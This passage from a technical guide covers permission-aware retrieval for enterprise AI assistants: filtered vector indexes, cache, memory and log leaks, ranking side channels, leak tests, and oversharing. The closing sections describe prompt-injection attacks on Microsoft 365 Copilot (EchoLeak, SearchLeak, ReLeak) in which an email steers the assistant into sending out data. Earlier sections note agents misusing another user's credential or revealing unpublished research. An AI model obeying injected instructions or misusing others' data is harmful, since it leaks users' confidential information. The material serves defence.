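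The usual measure of quality is *recall*, the share of the nearest readable passages that the search returns. If an exact search would give Mara ten passages and the approximate search finds eight of them, recall is 80%. Low recall doesn't expose restricted passages, but it can still do harm. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) gives the example of a hospital, where missing one record that a doctor is allowed to read could change a treatment decision. The doctor can't tell a missed record from one that doesn't exist.

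### Why a filter damages the graph search

Post-filtering can return only those passages in the candidate list that the user may read. If Mara may read 5% of passages, a list of 40 candidates will contain two she can read on average, so a request for ten will usually fall short.

The search could instead ignore forbidden points and move only between readable ones, but this can cut off parts of the graph. Patel, Guestrin and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACORN* that HNSW saves space by leaving out a direct link from *v* to *b* if a nearby point *a* already connects them. If Mara may read *v* and *b* but not *a*, the search can no longer get from *v* to *b* by that route. Even without this effect, when 5% of passages are readable, a point with 32 links has a 0.95³² ≈ 19% chance of having no readable neighbour, which would make it a dead end.

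A third approach lets the search pass through forbidden points without returning them. These points affect only the search's route, and their text stays in the index. In FAISS, a widely used search library, forbidden points still take up places on the candidate list. When a filter excludes 90% of the points, the list fills with forbidden ones and recall drops sharply.

Amanbayev and colleagues tested FAISS, the vector database Milvus and PostgreSQL's pgvector extension on collections of up to 2.6 million vectors. Stricter filters generally lowered recall in both pre-filtering and post-filtering systems, but Milvus was an exception for two reasons. First, it keeps separate lists for allowed points and for points it uses only to navigate the graph. Second, when a filter excludes more than 93% of the vectors, it compares the query with every allowed vector instead of searching the graph. This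 exact search took between 1 and 5 milliseconds for a typical segment of the data. Milvus also switches to it if the graph search returns fewer than *k* results.

PostgreSQL's row-level security hides every forbidden row, but if the database searches the graph first and applies the rule afterwards, Mara may get few results or none. PostgreSQL chooses between this plan and an exact search of the permitted rows by estimating how much work each would take. In the pgvector tests, it often chose the graph when the exact search would have found everything in about the same time. Developers should check the plan for important queries, and an ordinary index on the columns that the filter uses gives the database better options.

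Any approximate search on a shared graph also weakens the guarantee that comes from leaving forbidden passages out. The graph's links depend on every passage in the index, so adding or deleting the redundancy plan could change the search's route and whether it finds a page Mara may read. Mara would struggle to learn anything from this, but a company that needs the strict guarantee must use exact search or an index that contains only passages the user may read.

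### Exact search over a small permitted set

When a user is allowed to read only a small part of the index, it is often best to compare the question with every passage they are allowed to read. If Mara is allowed to read 5% of a million passages, the search makes 50,000 comparisons instead of a million. Recall is perfect, and the result doesn't depend on forbidden passages.

The set size at which graph search becomes faster than exact search depends on what the graph contains. Han and colleagues found that exact search was faster than searching a graph of the same vectors when there were fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 vectors. Milvus uses exact search for much larger sets, up to 7% of the data, because it would otherwise have to search a shared graph in which most points are forbidden.

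Amanbayev and colleagues also tested an index that groups vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the question. The search can skip forbidden vectors in a cluster without breaking any path. They suggest considering this design when users are allowed to read less than about 5% of the data, and a graph index when they are allowed to read more than about 20%.

### Graphs that allow for filters

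Patel and colleagues designed ACORN to keep the readable part of a graph connected whatever the filter. It collects *γ* times as many candidate links per point as HNSW does. During a search, code ignores links to forbidden points and follows those that remain. A simple choice is

*γ* = 1 / (the smallest readable share that the graph must handle)

If the chosen minimum share of readable points is 5%, *γ* is 20. A point with 32 links would then have 640, of which 32 on average lead to readable points, and the chance that none do is negligible. Below that minimum share, ACORN switches to exact search. To save memory, it stores only the nearest links in full and reaches many of the others through neighbours of neighbours. A lighter version, ACORN-1, expands the links only during the search, so it builds the index 9 to 53 times faster but answers as few as a fifth as many questions per second.

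At 90% recall, the full version of ACORN answered between 2 and 1,000 times as many questions per second as earlier methods, with the largest gain on a collection of 25 million vectors. ACORN also suits permissions that change often, because its links don't depend on who may read what. An administrator can change a folder's readers without rebuilding the graph.

Filtered-DiskANN (Gollapudi, Karia and colleagues, 2023) uses the labels when it builds the graph. It adds links between points that share a label, starts each search at a point with the right label and visits only points that match. According to Patel and colleagues, the method outperformed earlier ones but supports only about 1,000 labels and simple matches. A company with a few dozen stable groups could work within that label limit, but one where employees share files with individual colleagues would soon exceed it.

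### Separate indexes

If the firm that runs Mara's assistant gives each customer its own index, no other customer's passages can displace hers or block a search path. Customers rarely share documents, so separate indexes require almost no duplicate storage. The server must choose the index based on the verified principal. Each index still needs a filter to enforce permissions within the company.

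Roles overlap much more than tenants do. If each role has its own index, that index must contain a copy of every passage the role may read, so every index holds a copy of a company-wide memo. Han and colleagues measure this duplication as *storage amplification*, the total number of stored vectors divided by the number of distinct ones. In their three test collections, one index per role raised it to between 5.3 and 15.1. Somebody with several roles also needs several searches, unless the company builds an index for each combination of roles, which takes far more space.

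### HoneyBee

A middle course is to duplicate passages only where doing so saves the most search time. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) starts with one partition that contains everything. It repeatedly takes the largest partition and moves roles out of it into a new one, copying any passages that both partitions need. Each time, it chooses the move with the greatest estimated time saving per unit of extra storage. It stops when it reaches a storage limit that the administrator sets. A partition can still contain passages that some of its users may not read, so searches of that partition still need a filter.

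The tests of HoneyBee used a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. They compared it with PostgreSQL's row-level security on one shared index, at 95% recall. Storage figures are multiples of the shared index's size.

| Pattern of permissions | Average share a user may read | Storage with one index per role | Storage with one per combination of roles | HoneyBee's speed |
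|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments and offices in a tree | 3.6% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 times as fast, with 1.4 times the storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 | 74.9 | 1.3 times as fast, with 1.9 times the storage |
| Two levels of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7.0 | 134 | Over twice as fast, with about 3 times the storage |
| Two levels of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7.0 | 408 | Little to gain |

The method works best when permissions follow a clear hierarchy and each user has access to little of the data. With random permissions, there are few ways to split the data cleanly. In the last row, users have access to so much of the data that even a full set of role indexes was hardly faster than the shared index. HoneyBee can also use a better graph, such as ACORN, in its partitions. With ACORN, it was about three times as fast as a single ACORN index and used 1.2 times the storage.

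### VEDA and EffVEDA

HoneyBee keeps all of a role's passages together in one partition. VEDA, a system by Han and colleagues, divides the data more finely. It first groups passages that are readable by exactly the same roles. It then copies groups into larger ones until it reaches a storage limit, which adds nothing forbidden to anyone's index. It also merges small groups when that would save time. Merging takes no extra storage, but it can mix in passages that some users aren't allowed to read. VEDA builds graphs for large groups and searches small ones exactly.

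To decide which changes are worthwhile, VEDA estimates how much forbidden passages slow down each search. The *inflation factor* of an index *I* for a role *u* is

*λ* = |*I*| / |*I* ∩ *D*ᵤ|, rounded up to a whole number

An index of 10,000 passages of which a role may read 2,500 has *λ* = 4, so the search needs a candidate list four times as long. For one test configuration, the researchers measured search times and fitted the formula

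cost = 0.0821 log₂|*I*| + 0.1159 *λ* *ef* + 2.3110

With *ef* = 100, the formula gives the following costs:

| Index | *λ* | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 passages, all readable | 1 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 passages, 5% readable | 20 | 236 |
| 1,000,000 passages, 80% readable | 2 | 27 |

The size of the index hardly affects the amount of computation, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Most of the computation comes from the forbidden passages. The formula again assumes that readable passages are evenly spread, so it will underestimate the computation needed when Mara asks about redundancies.

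VEDA also saves time by first searching the indexes that contain only readable passages and noting the distance of the *k*th best result. It then makes a short search of each mixed index, and continues only if that index might contain something closer. At least 68% of visits to mixed indexes ended after the short search.

EffVEDA is a version that plans the groups more simply. On a collection of a million image vectors, it took 2 to 4 seconds to plan them, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA. The researchers compared both with HoneyBee and with SIEVE, which builds extra indexes for filters that were common in past searches. All four systems had a storage limit of 1.1 times the original data. The table shows how many times as fast VEDA and EffVEDA were:

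| Collection | Vectors | Roles | VEDA against SIEVE | EffVEDA against SIEVE | VEDA against HoneyBee | EffVEDA against HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT-1M (images) | 1,000,000 | 82 | 2.24 | 2.22 | 13.17 | 12.55 |
| PAPER (text) | 2,029,997 | 87 | 5.60 | 4.19 | 42.61 | 32.59 |
| Amazon book reviews | 212,404 | 64 | 2.61 | 2.56 | 8.69 | 8.46 |

The gap with HoneyBee would probably be smaller with more storage, because VEDA's advantage was largest when storage was tight and HoneyBee's own best result used 1.4 times as much storage as the original data. The permissions were also artificial, based on the invented organisations in the OrgAccess benchmark.

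Han and colleagues concede that one shared index with post-filtering is more efficient than splitting the data when a user may read most of it. In a test with users who held several roles, they therefore also kept a shared index and used it for anyone who could read more than 80% of the data. A likely reason is that, at 80% readable, the shared index takes less than twice as much work to search as one with no forbidden passages (see the cost table), and it needs no copies.

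VEDA's copies also create a security risk when permissions change, because VEDA doesn't filter results from indexes that should contain only passages the user can read. If an administrator removes "sales" from a document and the program updates the document's label but not the partitions, Mara's search can still return the document. Code should therefore check the current label of every result before adding it to the prompt, including results from the unfiltered indexes. Checking ten results takes almost no time.

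Published speeds are a poor guide to how an index will perform on a company's own data. Patel and colleagues found that ACORN-1 came close to the full version of ACORN, but in a test by Han and colleagues, ACORN-1's recall stayed below 40%, while the full version reached 94% to 97%. Lim and colleagues showed that one index could look nearly perfect or much worse on the same vectors, depending on how the testers assigned labels. They also found that common benchmarks contain mostly easy questions. A company should test with its own permissions and include questions about subjects that most staff aren't allowed to read about.

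### Choosing for three organisations

Suppose each of the following organisations wants ten readable passages per question, and each vector has 768 numbers.

A software firm has 400 customers with 5,000 passages each, two million in total, and employees may read most of their own company's files. In one shared index, each customer could read only 0.25% of the data, so post-filtering would have to retrieve about 4,000 candidates to expect ten readable ones. The firm should instead give each customer a separate index and search it exactly. That takes at most 5,000 comparisons and misses none of the closest matches. The same search can skip passages that the employee may not read. If one customer grows to a million passages, the firm can build a graph index for that customer alone.

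**An engineering consultancy with open files** may let each employee read about 90% of a million passages. The forbidden 10% differs from person to person, because only a project's team can read its confidential work. Separate indexes would therefore hold many copies of nearly every passage. With a single graph and post-filtering, the search needs about 11 candidates on average to find ten permitted passages, so fetching 30 is enough for most questions. However, a question about another team's confidential project may return 30 forbidden passages. If fewer than ten passages remain after filtering, the program should run an exact search of everything the person may read. That search is slow because it makes 900,000 comparisons, but few questions will need it.

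**A hospital group with 80 overlapping roles.** Each role may read about 5% of two million passages, or 100,000. The group has several options:

| Design | Vectors stored | Work for one role's question |
|---|---|---|
| One graph with post-filtering | 2 million | 200 candidates on average, far more for some subjects |
| Exact search of readable passages | 2 million | 100,000 comparisons |
| One index per role | 8 million | One search of a graph with no forbidden passages |
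| Hybrid partitions at 1.1 times the storage | 2.2 million | A few searches, some with a filter |

The hospital should start with exact search, because a missed record could harm a patient and 100,000 comparisons take about 77 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. If thousands of staff ask questions at once and the servers can't keep up, it should try hybrid partitions next, because the roles are stable and each covers a small part of the data. If permissions change every hour as patients move between wards, a graph like ACORN's would be easier to maintain, because changing who can read a record doesn't change the graph's links.

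## Caches, memory and shared statistics, and tests for leaks

A permission filter protects only the text that goes through it. Assistants also keep text from earlier questions, including finished answers, notes, conversations and logs. Any of these can expose the redundancy plan to Mara without a new search.

### An answer cached for the wrong reader

Running a language model costs time and money, and employees often ask the same questions. An *answer cache* saves each answer under a *key* and returns it when a later request produces the same key. Suppose a developer uses the question alone as the key:

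```
// Faulty. The key leaves out who is asking
answer = cache.get(question)
if answer is missing:
    passages = search(question, principal)
    answer = model(instructions, question, passages)
    cache.set(question, answer)
return answer
```

The search function and its filter are correct, but Mara still learns about the job cuts:

| Time | Event | What the permission filter does |
|---|---|---|
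| 9:00 | Priya, who belongs to "hr-leads", asks "What should I plan for next quarter?" | Correctly releases the redundancy plan |
| 9:01 | The model answers that the sales team will shrink by a fifth, and the program caches the answer | Nothing |
| 9:20 | Mara types the same question and receives Priya's answer | Nothing, because no search takes place |

The answer depends on who asked, so the key must too. A safe key includes everything that can change the answer:

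key = (tenant, user, groups, question, conversation so far, version of the instructions and model)

Mara can then receive only answers prepared for her. This loses much of the saving, because repeated questions often come from different people. Leaving out the user would let Mara and colleagues in the same groups receive the same answers, but that is safe only if no access list names an individual.

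Even the full key stays the same when an administrator removes "sales" from the access list on the sales targets, so Mara would keep getting the old answer. *FinCacheServe* (2026) describes an answer cache for financial documents that also records which answers depend on each document. When a document changes, the system discards every answer built on it. A company could do the same whenever a document's permissions change.

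Another option is to store each answer with the identifiers of all the passages in its prompt, and check that a new reader may read every one before reusing the answer. Mara fails the check on the redundancy plan, so the program runs a new search for her. People in different groups can share an answer if they may all read its sources. The list must include passages that the answer doesn't cite, because the model may have used them anyway. The list doesn't include what Priya said earlier in the conversation, so the cache should share only answers to opening questions.

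Caches of search and tool results need the same care. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (tianpan.co, 2026), a post by a software practitioner, describes tools that cache results by the query alone. When a second user sends the same query, the cache returns the first user's data without contacting the underlying system, which would have refused the request.

Even with a correct key, a cache can leak data if the underlying software mixes up replies. The same post recounts a 2023 ChatGPT fault in which a cancelled request left data on a shared connection to the cache. The next request on that connection received the previous user's response, and some people's names, billing addresses and partial card numbers leaked. Code can guard against this by storing the principal in each cache entry and comparing it with the current principal before using the entry.

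### Caches that match similar questions

A *semantic cache* turns each question into a vector and reuses an old answer if the new question is similar enough. Mara could ask "What should my team prepare for next quarter?" and receive Priya's answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that such caches are naturally open to attack, because the loose matching that makes them useful also lets different requests match easily.

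*Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian et al., 2026) tested several caches on 3,225 pairs of requests, covering six kinds of change that can make an old answer unsafe to reuse, including a change in authorisation. With GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, 21% of reused answers were unsafe at a minimum similarity of 0.70, and still 10% at 0.90. The rate was between 0.2% and 0.4% for the researchers' own system, which compares the conditions behind the old answer with those of the new request.

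The test pairs deliberately included difficult changes, so these rates don't show how often a company's cache would leak. But there is no reason to accept even a 0.2% rate for permissions, because code can compare them without error. The cache should first select the entries Mara may receive, then search those for a similar question.

*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) runs a new search before reusing an answer. It requires a similar question, a large overlap between the old and new passages, unchanged versions of the shared passages, and new passages that cover the words of the answer. None of these conditions mentions the user. If the new search applies Mara's permissions, the overlap gives some protection. The paper measures it with the Jaccard index, the number of shared passages divided by the number of distinct ones:

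| | Passages |
|---|---|
| Priya's search | Redundancy plan, company calendar, parking rules |
| Mara's search | Sales targets, company calendar, parking rules |
| Overlap | 2 shared out of 4 distinct = 0.5 |

With longer lists, one forbidden passage has little effect on the overlap. If each search returns ten passages and nine are the same, the overlap is 9/11 ≈ 0.82, which could well be enough for the cache to reuse an answer based partly on the redundancy plan.

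### Memory shared between users

Many agents save notes about their work and search them later. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves notes on how one scientist runs crystallography experiments. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent draws on those notes and reveals unpublished research. The leak happens without an attack, because the agent saved whatever would help with future tasks and did not record who was allowed to read it.

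*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents that share one memory among several people. Its 2,218 checks, spread over 91 long conversations, covered whether agents were useful, respected access limits and forgot what users had asked them to delete. These goals were consistently in tension, and the paper concludes that current agents are far from reliable enough for institutions to share.

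The harm can go beyond disclosure if the memory contains passwords. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied agents that could log in to the accounts of 99 simulated users. The agents misused another person's credential mainly when the memory held no credential for the current user and just one from someone else, worded as if it were the user's own. Naming the owner in each note helps, but the paper treats this as a second layer behind access control.

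Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that code can enforce before the model runs. Each note records its audience, the people present in the conversation it came from. If *V* is the set of people who will see the next answer, the agent may use note *m* only if

*V* ⊆ audience(*m*)

If Priya mentions the redundancies in a private chat, the note's audience is Priya alone. The system can't include that note in a prompt for Mara or for a channel that includes both of them. The system can use a note from that channel when Mara later asks a question by herself, because she was there. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public notes.

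No forbidden fact entered a prompt in any of Liu's 79 invented scenarios. Liu notes that this follows from the rule, so the result mainly confirms that the code applied the rule correctly. The system shows summaries that merge several conversations only to the agent's owner, because these summaries don't record where each fact came from.

Notes based on documents need a further check. Suppose the assistant quotes the sales targets to Mara and saves a note about them. If she later leaves the sales team, she will still be in the note's audience. The note should therefore include the identifiers of its source passages, and code should check her current access to those passages each time the note is retrieved.

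### Conversations after a revocation

The model receives the earlier conversation with every new question, so it can keep using a passage long after the search that found it. Suppose Mara asks about the sales targets at 9:50 and loses access to them at 10:00. At 10:05, she asks, "How do those figures compare with last year's?" The filter now excludes the targets from her search results, but the conversation still contains them.

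To prevent this, code has to store the passage identifiers with each turn and recheck Mara's access to those passages before building the next prompt. It should leave out every passage she may no longer read, along with any answer that used it. Summaries of long conversations need the same check as summaries of documents.

Whether to let Mara scroll up to the old answer is a separate decision. She has already read it, and the company may need to keep a record, but hiding it would stop her from copying its figures months later.

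An agent also shouldn't rely on a remembered permission. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests agents on permissions that change after the agents write their memory. In one example, an agent may still edit a document after one revocation because other grants remain, but a later revocation removes its right to edit. A note in memory that the agent may edit the document would be correct after the first revocation but wrong after the second. Code that checks the current permissions would be correct both times.

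### Logs

Developers often log prompts, tool results and answers to help them investigate faults. When Priya asks about redundancies, this puts a copy of the plan in the log, where any engineer with log access can read it. If the company uses an outside monitoring service, that service may also receive a copy.

Logging the identifiers and versions of the passages is safer than logging their text. An engineer who needs the text then has to open the document with their own permissions. Questions and answers can be confidential too, so if the company must keep them, it should limit who can read them and delete them after a set time. The assistant should never search its own logs as ordinary documents.

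### Word statistics from forbidden documents

The filter can also work perfectly and still let forbidden documents affect the order of the results. This happens in searches for exact words, which usually give rare words more weight. In one common formula, a document's score for a word is

score = *tf* × (1 + ln(*N* / (*df* + 1)))

Here *tf* is the number of times the word appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the index, and *df* is the number that contain the word. Suppose the index holds a million documents and "Elm" appears only once, in a note that Mara wrote. Her note scores 1 + ln(500,000) ≈ 14.1. If nine documents she can't read also mention Elm, *df* is 10 and her note scores 12.4.

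Büttcher and Clarke's *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (2005) showed that an ordinary user could work out from these scores how many files contained a given word, even though the search removed forbidden files from the results. They proposed a strict standard, under which no aspect of the results, including their order, may depend on files the user can't read. Their search system met this standard by calculating the statistics only from files the user could read.

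In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues demonstrated the leak on real services, including the code-hosting site GitHub and the database service Orchestrate.io. They planted long random words in their private test documents and, from another account, identified which words were there without a single error. Short words gave many false alarms because they also appeared in other people's files. Hiding the scores did not stop the leak, since on GitHub the order of the results was enough to reveal the words.

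Pre-filtering doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. When the researchers put the permission filter in the query itself, Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, still counted words across everyone's documents.

Mara normally sees an answer rather than a ranked list, so she would learn much less this way. But forbidden documents could still affect which permitted passages reach her prompt. A separate index for each tenant stops the leak between companies, but not between departments. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the word counts from public text instead. Counts for all of English Wikipedia would need about 250 megabytes, and using public counts slowed their searches by about 1%. Cosine similarity avoids this leak because it compares only the question and one passage.

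### Response times from shared prompt caches

Language model providers also keep caches. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can reuse its calculations for that part, so the second answer starts sooner. This doesn't change what the model can write, but the faster start can reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. The researchers could test whether someone had sent a particular text but found no practical way to recover an unknown prompt.

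*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now separate their caches by account or organisation. It investigates whether a gateway undoes this separation when it sends many customers' requests through shared credentials. A firm that serves 400 customers through one provider account should ask the provider whether those customers share a cache.

Within one company, Mara and the HR department may still share a cache. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which removes the leak completely. A company can also give groups of employees separate provider accounts. To exploit a shared cache, Mara would have to guess the beginning of an HR prompt word for word, so a badly keyed answer cache is a far more urgent problem.

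### Tests for leaks

Testing the prompt for leaks is better than testing the answer, because a model may receive the redundancy plan without mentioning it. Liu's system saves the exact text sent to the model and counts any forbidden fact in it as a leak, whatever the model writes.

The simplest test uses a dummy document that only "hr-leads" may read and that contains an invented word found nowhere else. Priya asks about the document first, and then Mara asks the same question. The invented word should appear in Priya's prompt but not in Mara's prompt, answer or notes. If only Mara asked, the test could pass because the document never reached the index. Priya's question also fills the cache, so the test can catch the 9:20 mistake.

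Some cache faults appear only when requests overlap, so tianpan.co recommends testing with two users at the same time. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 at random, a test with 100 requests has only about a 10% chance of finding it, while a test with 3,000 has a 95% chance.

Marked values also help to distinguish leaked data from invented data. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee who received two bank balances from the company's agent, Muse, but had never discussed banking with it. Employees worried that Muse was mixing up accounts, but it had also made up information about purchases, and the cause remains unclear. A random value planted in one account and found in another would clearly be a leak.

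A stricter test compares two copies of the index that differ only in whether they contain the redundancy plan. If *D* is the full index, Mara's question *q* should produce the same prompt from both, character for character:

prompt(*q*, Mara, *D*) = prompt(*q*, Mara, *D* without the plan)

This test can detect influences that leave no forbidden words, such as a gap left by post-filtering or a ranking changed by word statistics. The tester has to fix the date and any random choices, or the prompts will differ for harmless reasons. An approximate search can also occasionally fail the test because its graph depends on every passage. If the cache answers Mara directly, there is no prompt to compare, so the tester should compare the answers.

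To test revocation, the tester gives Mara access to a marked document, asks about it, withdraws her access and continues the same conversation. The next prompt sent to the model should not contain the marked word, even in the earlier turns or any summary. If it does, the tester can repeat the question to measure how long revocation takes, including any delay in updating permissions in the index.

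Those three tests use invented data. For real questions, the system can log the principal and the identifiers of every passage, note and cached answer it used. A program then checks that the principal was allowed to read each one. The program should get the permissions from the source system, because a wrong label in the index would cause the same error in both the filter and the check.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

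Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can answer questions from a user's own emails and files. A company can set a data loss prevention policy to keep some of this text, such as anything labelled "Confidential", from the model even though the user can read it. Microsoft states that Copilot may still cite an excluded item but doesn't access its content. In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

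Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* and TechInformed (2026) together give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft logs it as CW1226324 and starts to deploy a fix within three hours |
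| 10 February | Microsoft dates the problem to 21 January and continues to roll out the fix |
| 18 February | Microsoft is contacting some of the affected users |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected systems |

The Stack notes that 21 January may be the date of the first reports or of the update that caused the fault. Microsoft's notices do not give the number of organisations or emails involved.

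Copilot summarised these emails only for the people who had written them. Microsoft told The Stack that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Mara could have received a summary of her own confidential emails, but not of Priya's. The fault did not affect inboxes, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent messages may include the incoming emails they reply to. By Microsoft's account, the access permissions worked, but the policy that should have kept the text from the model failed.

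A marked dummy email in each folder would have caught the fault. Office365ITPros ran a test like this after the fix, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The article calls Sent Items an easy place to test, since confidential messages end up there. Testing only the inbox would have missed the fault, because the policy worked there. Companies should repeat the test regularly, as a later software update can break a working policy.

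The test with two users would have missed the fault, because Mara never received Priya's emails. A log of passage identifiers would have caught it only if the program checked the "Confidential" label as well as Mara's permissions.

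## What a correct permission filter does not prevent

A permission filter applies whatever permissions the company has recorded, including mistaken ones. Suppose an HR manager shares the redundancy plan with a colleague for comments but accidentally creates a link that anyone in the company can open. The indexing program correctly copies "all-staff" onto every passage, and the filter correctly finds that Mara belongs to that group. When she asks about next quarter, the answer she receives includes the job cuts.

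The tests for leaks wouldn't catch this, because a program that compares Mara's results with the permissions in SharePoint will find that she is allowed to read the plan.

### Oversharing

Engineers call this problem *oversharing*. Microsoft describes it as one of the most common risks for organisations that deploy Copilot, because the assistant can use anything the user already has permission to open. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual causes: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups that nobody has reviewed in years.

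Many overshared files stayed private in practice because nobody knew about them. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a fictional company with a budgeting site that few employees have heard of, so its owner never set proper permissions. Alex, a marketing specialist, could have opened the site but had no reason to look for it. When he asks Copilot about budgets, it answers from that site.

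Before he had the assistant, Alex would have had to know the site's address or correctly guess words in its files. Semantic search matches the meaning of his question, so it can find a file whose title and wording he would never have guessed. It also searches everything he can open each time he asks a question, so it can turn up confidential files even when he isn't looking for them.

Suppose each of 2,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally finding the open redundancy plan in a given month. The chance that at least one finds it that month is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the company then introduces an assistant and 5% of employees ask it what to plan for next quarter, 100 people could read about the job cuts.

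Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, but that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He gave no figures, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

A survey by Syskit gives some idea of how many companies check their permissions first. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports the answers of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees:

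| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had deployed or piloted an AI tool on Microsoft 365 data | 76% |
| Completed a thorough review of permissions before deployment | 43% |
| Leave SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions | 41% |
| Have files shared with "Everyone" | 33% |
| Say they know exactly who can access sensitive data at any moment | 83% |
| Could give an outside auditor a complete access report within an hour | 4% |

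Syskit sells governance tools for Microsoft 365, so it benefits if companies worry about their permissions. If the 327 respondents were a random sample, the 43% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but how Syskit found them and what each of them considered "thorough" matter more than sampling error. Some open sites are also harmless, such as one that holds the canteen menu. The gap between 83% and 4% is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered both questions.

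In the same survey, 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. If the head of HR builds such an agent and shares it with Mara, she can search with the head of HR's access, and the agent becomes another confused deputy.

To find overshared files, a company can look for sensitive files that many people can open. Code can count how many people have access to each file, and a model can flag files that appear to discuss salaries or redundancies. A person then checks the flagged files that the most people can open. A model is safe to use here because a false alarm only wastes some of the reviewer's time, and a missed file is no more exposed than before.

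### Attacks that use the reader's own rights

A permission filter checks who may read a passage but not who wrote it. If a stranger emails Mara, the filter lets the message into her prompt because she is allowed to read it. The stranger can use a prompt injection in the email to tell the assistant to send the sales targets to an outside address. Mara is also allowed to read the targets, so every permission check passes.

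Researchers have found this kind of flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot several times. Aim Security discovered one, EchoLeak, in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) calls it the first known attack on an AI system that needed no action by the victim. According to techwormom.pages.dev, any outsider could have started the attack by sending an email, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025.

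Researchers at Varonis found SearchLeak, which required the victim to click a link. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives severity scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's vulnerability database, while TechRadar reports 10 out of 10.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more flaws that Cato AI Labs had found. The victim didn't have to open the attacker's email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question.

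| Flaw | What an attacker could have taken | Known attacks on customers | When Microsoft fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Emails, Teams chats, and OneDrive and SharePoint files | Microsoft found no evidence of any | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Emails, calendar details and indexed files | Reported as a possible attack, not an actual theft | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Confidential work data, including emails, chats and files | Cato knows of none | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

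Nobody has reported a theft, but victims may not notice one, because the assistant can give them a normal answer while their data is being stolen. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato had told Microsoft about all three ReLeak flaws by 20 August, so the last fix took at least 12 weeks. Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of the three attacks.

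The team that found EchoLeak at Aim Security also found ReLeak, after Cato bought the company. According to the team, the second leak was possible because Copilot still could not reliably distinguish instructions from untrusted text, and each new feature added another way for data to get out.

### How much the filter still saves

Even when an attack succeeds, the filter limits what the attacker can take to *D*ᵤ, the passages that the user *u* may read.

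If Mara may read 50,000 of the company's million passages, the filter blocks access to the other 95%, including the redundancy plan if its permissions are correct. Investigators can also use a log of the passages in each prompt to work out which ones the attacker could have obtained.

However, an attacker can email many people at once. If *H* is the set of employees whose assistants follow the instruction, the attacker can reach

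the union of *D*ᵤ over every *u* in *H*

An attacker who gains access through ten employees from different departments, each able to read 5% of the index, could reach up to half of it. If one of those employees is Priya, the attacker can reach the redundancy plan. Oversharing makes this worse, since every file open to all staff is available through any one of them.

Limiting how much the assistant can retrieve per request reduces the loss further. If each search returns ten passages and a request allows at most 20 searches, one request can expose no more than 200 passages. The attacker can try again with another email, but repeated attempts give the security team more chances to notice.

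### Limits on where text can go

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, argues that this kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The filter reduces access to private data but can't eliminate it, because an assistant with none would be little use to Mara. Keeping out all text that an attacker might have written is also difficult, since Mara wants help with customer emails. The company has the most control over the ways to send data out.

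Code in the host program should therefore decide where the assistant may send anything. The safest default is to block every destination that isn't on an approved list. The list has to apply to every feature that can contact another computer, including those that run without the user's knowledge, because checking only the email tool leaves the other routes open.

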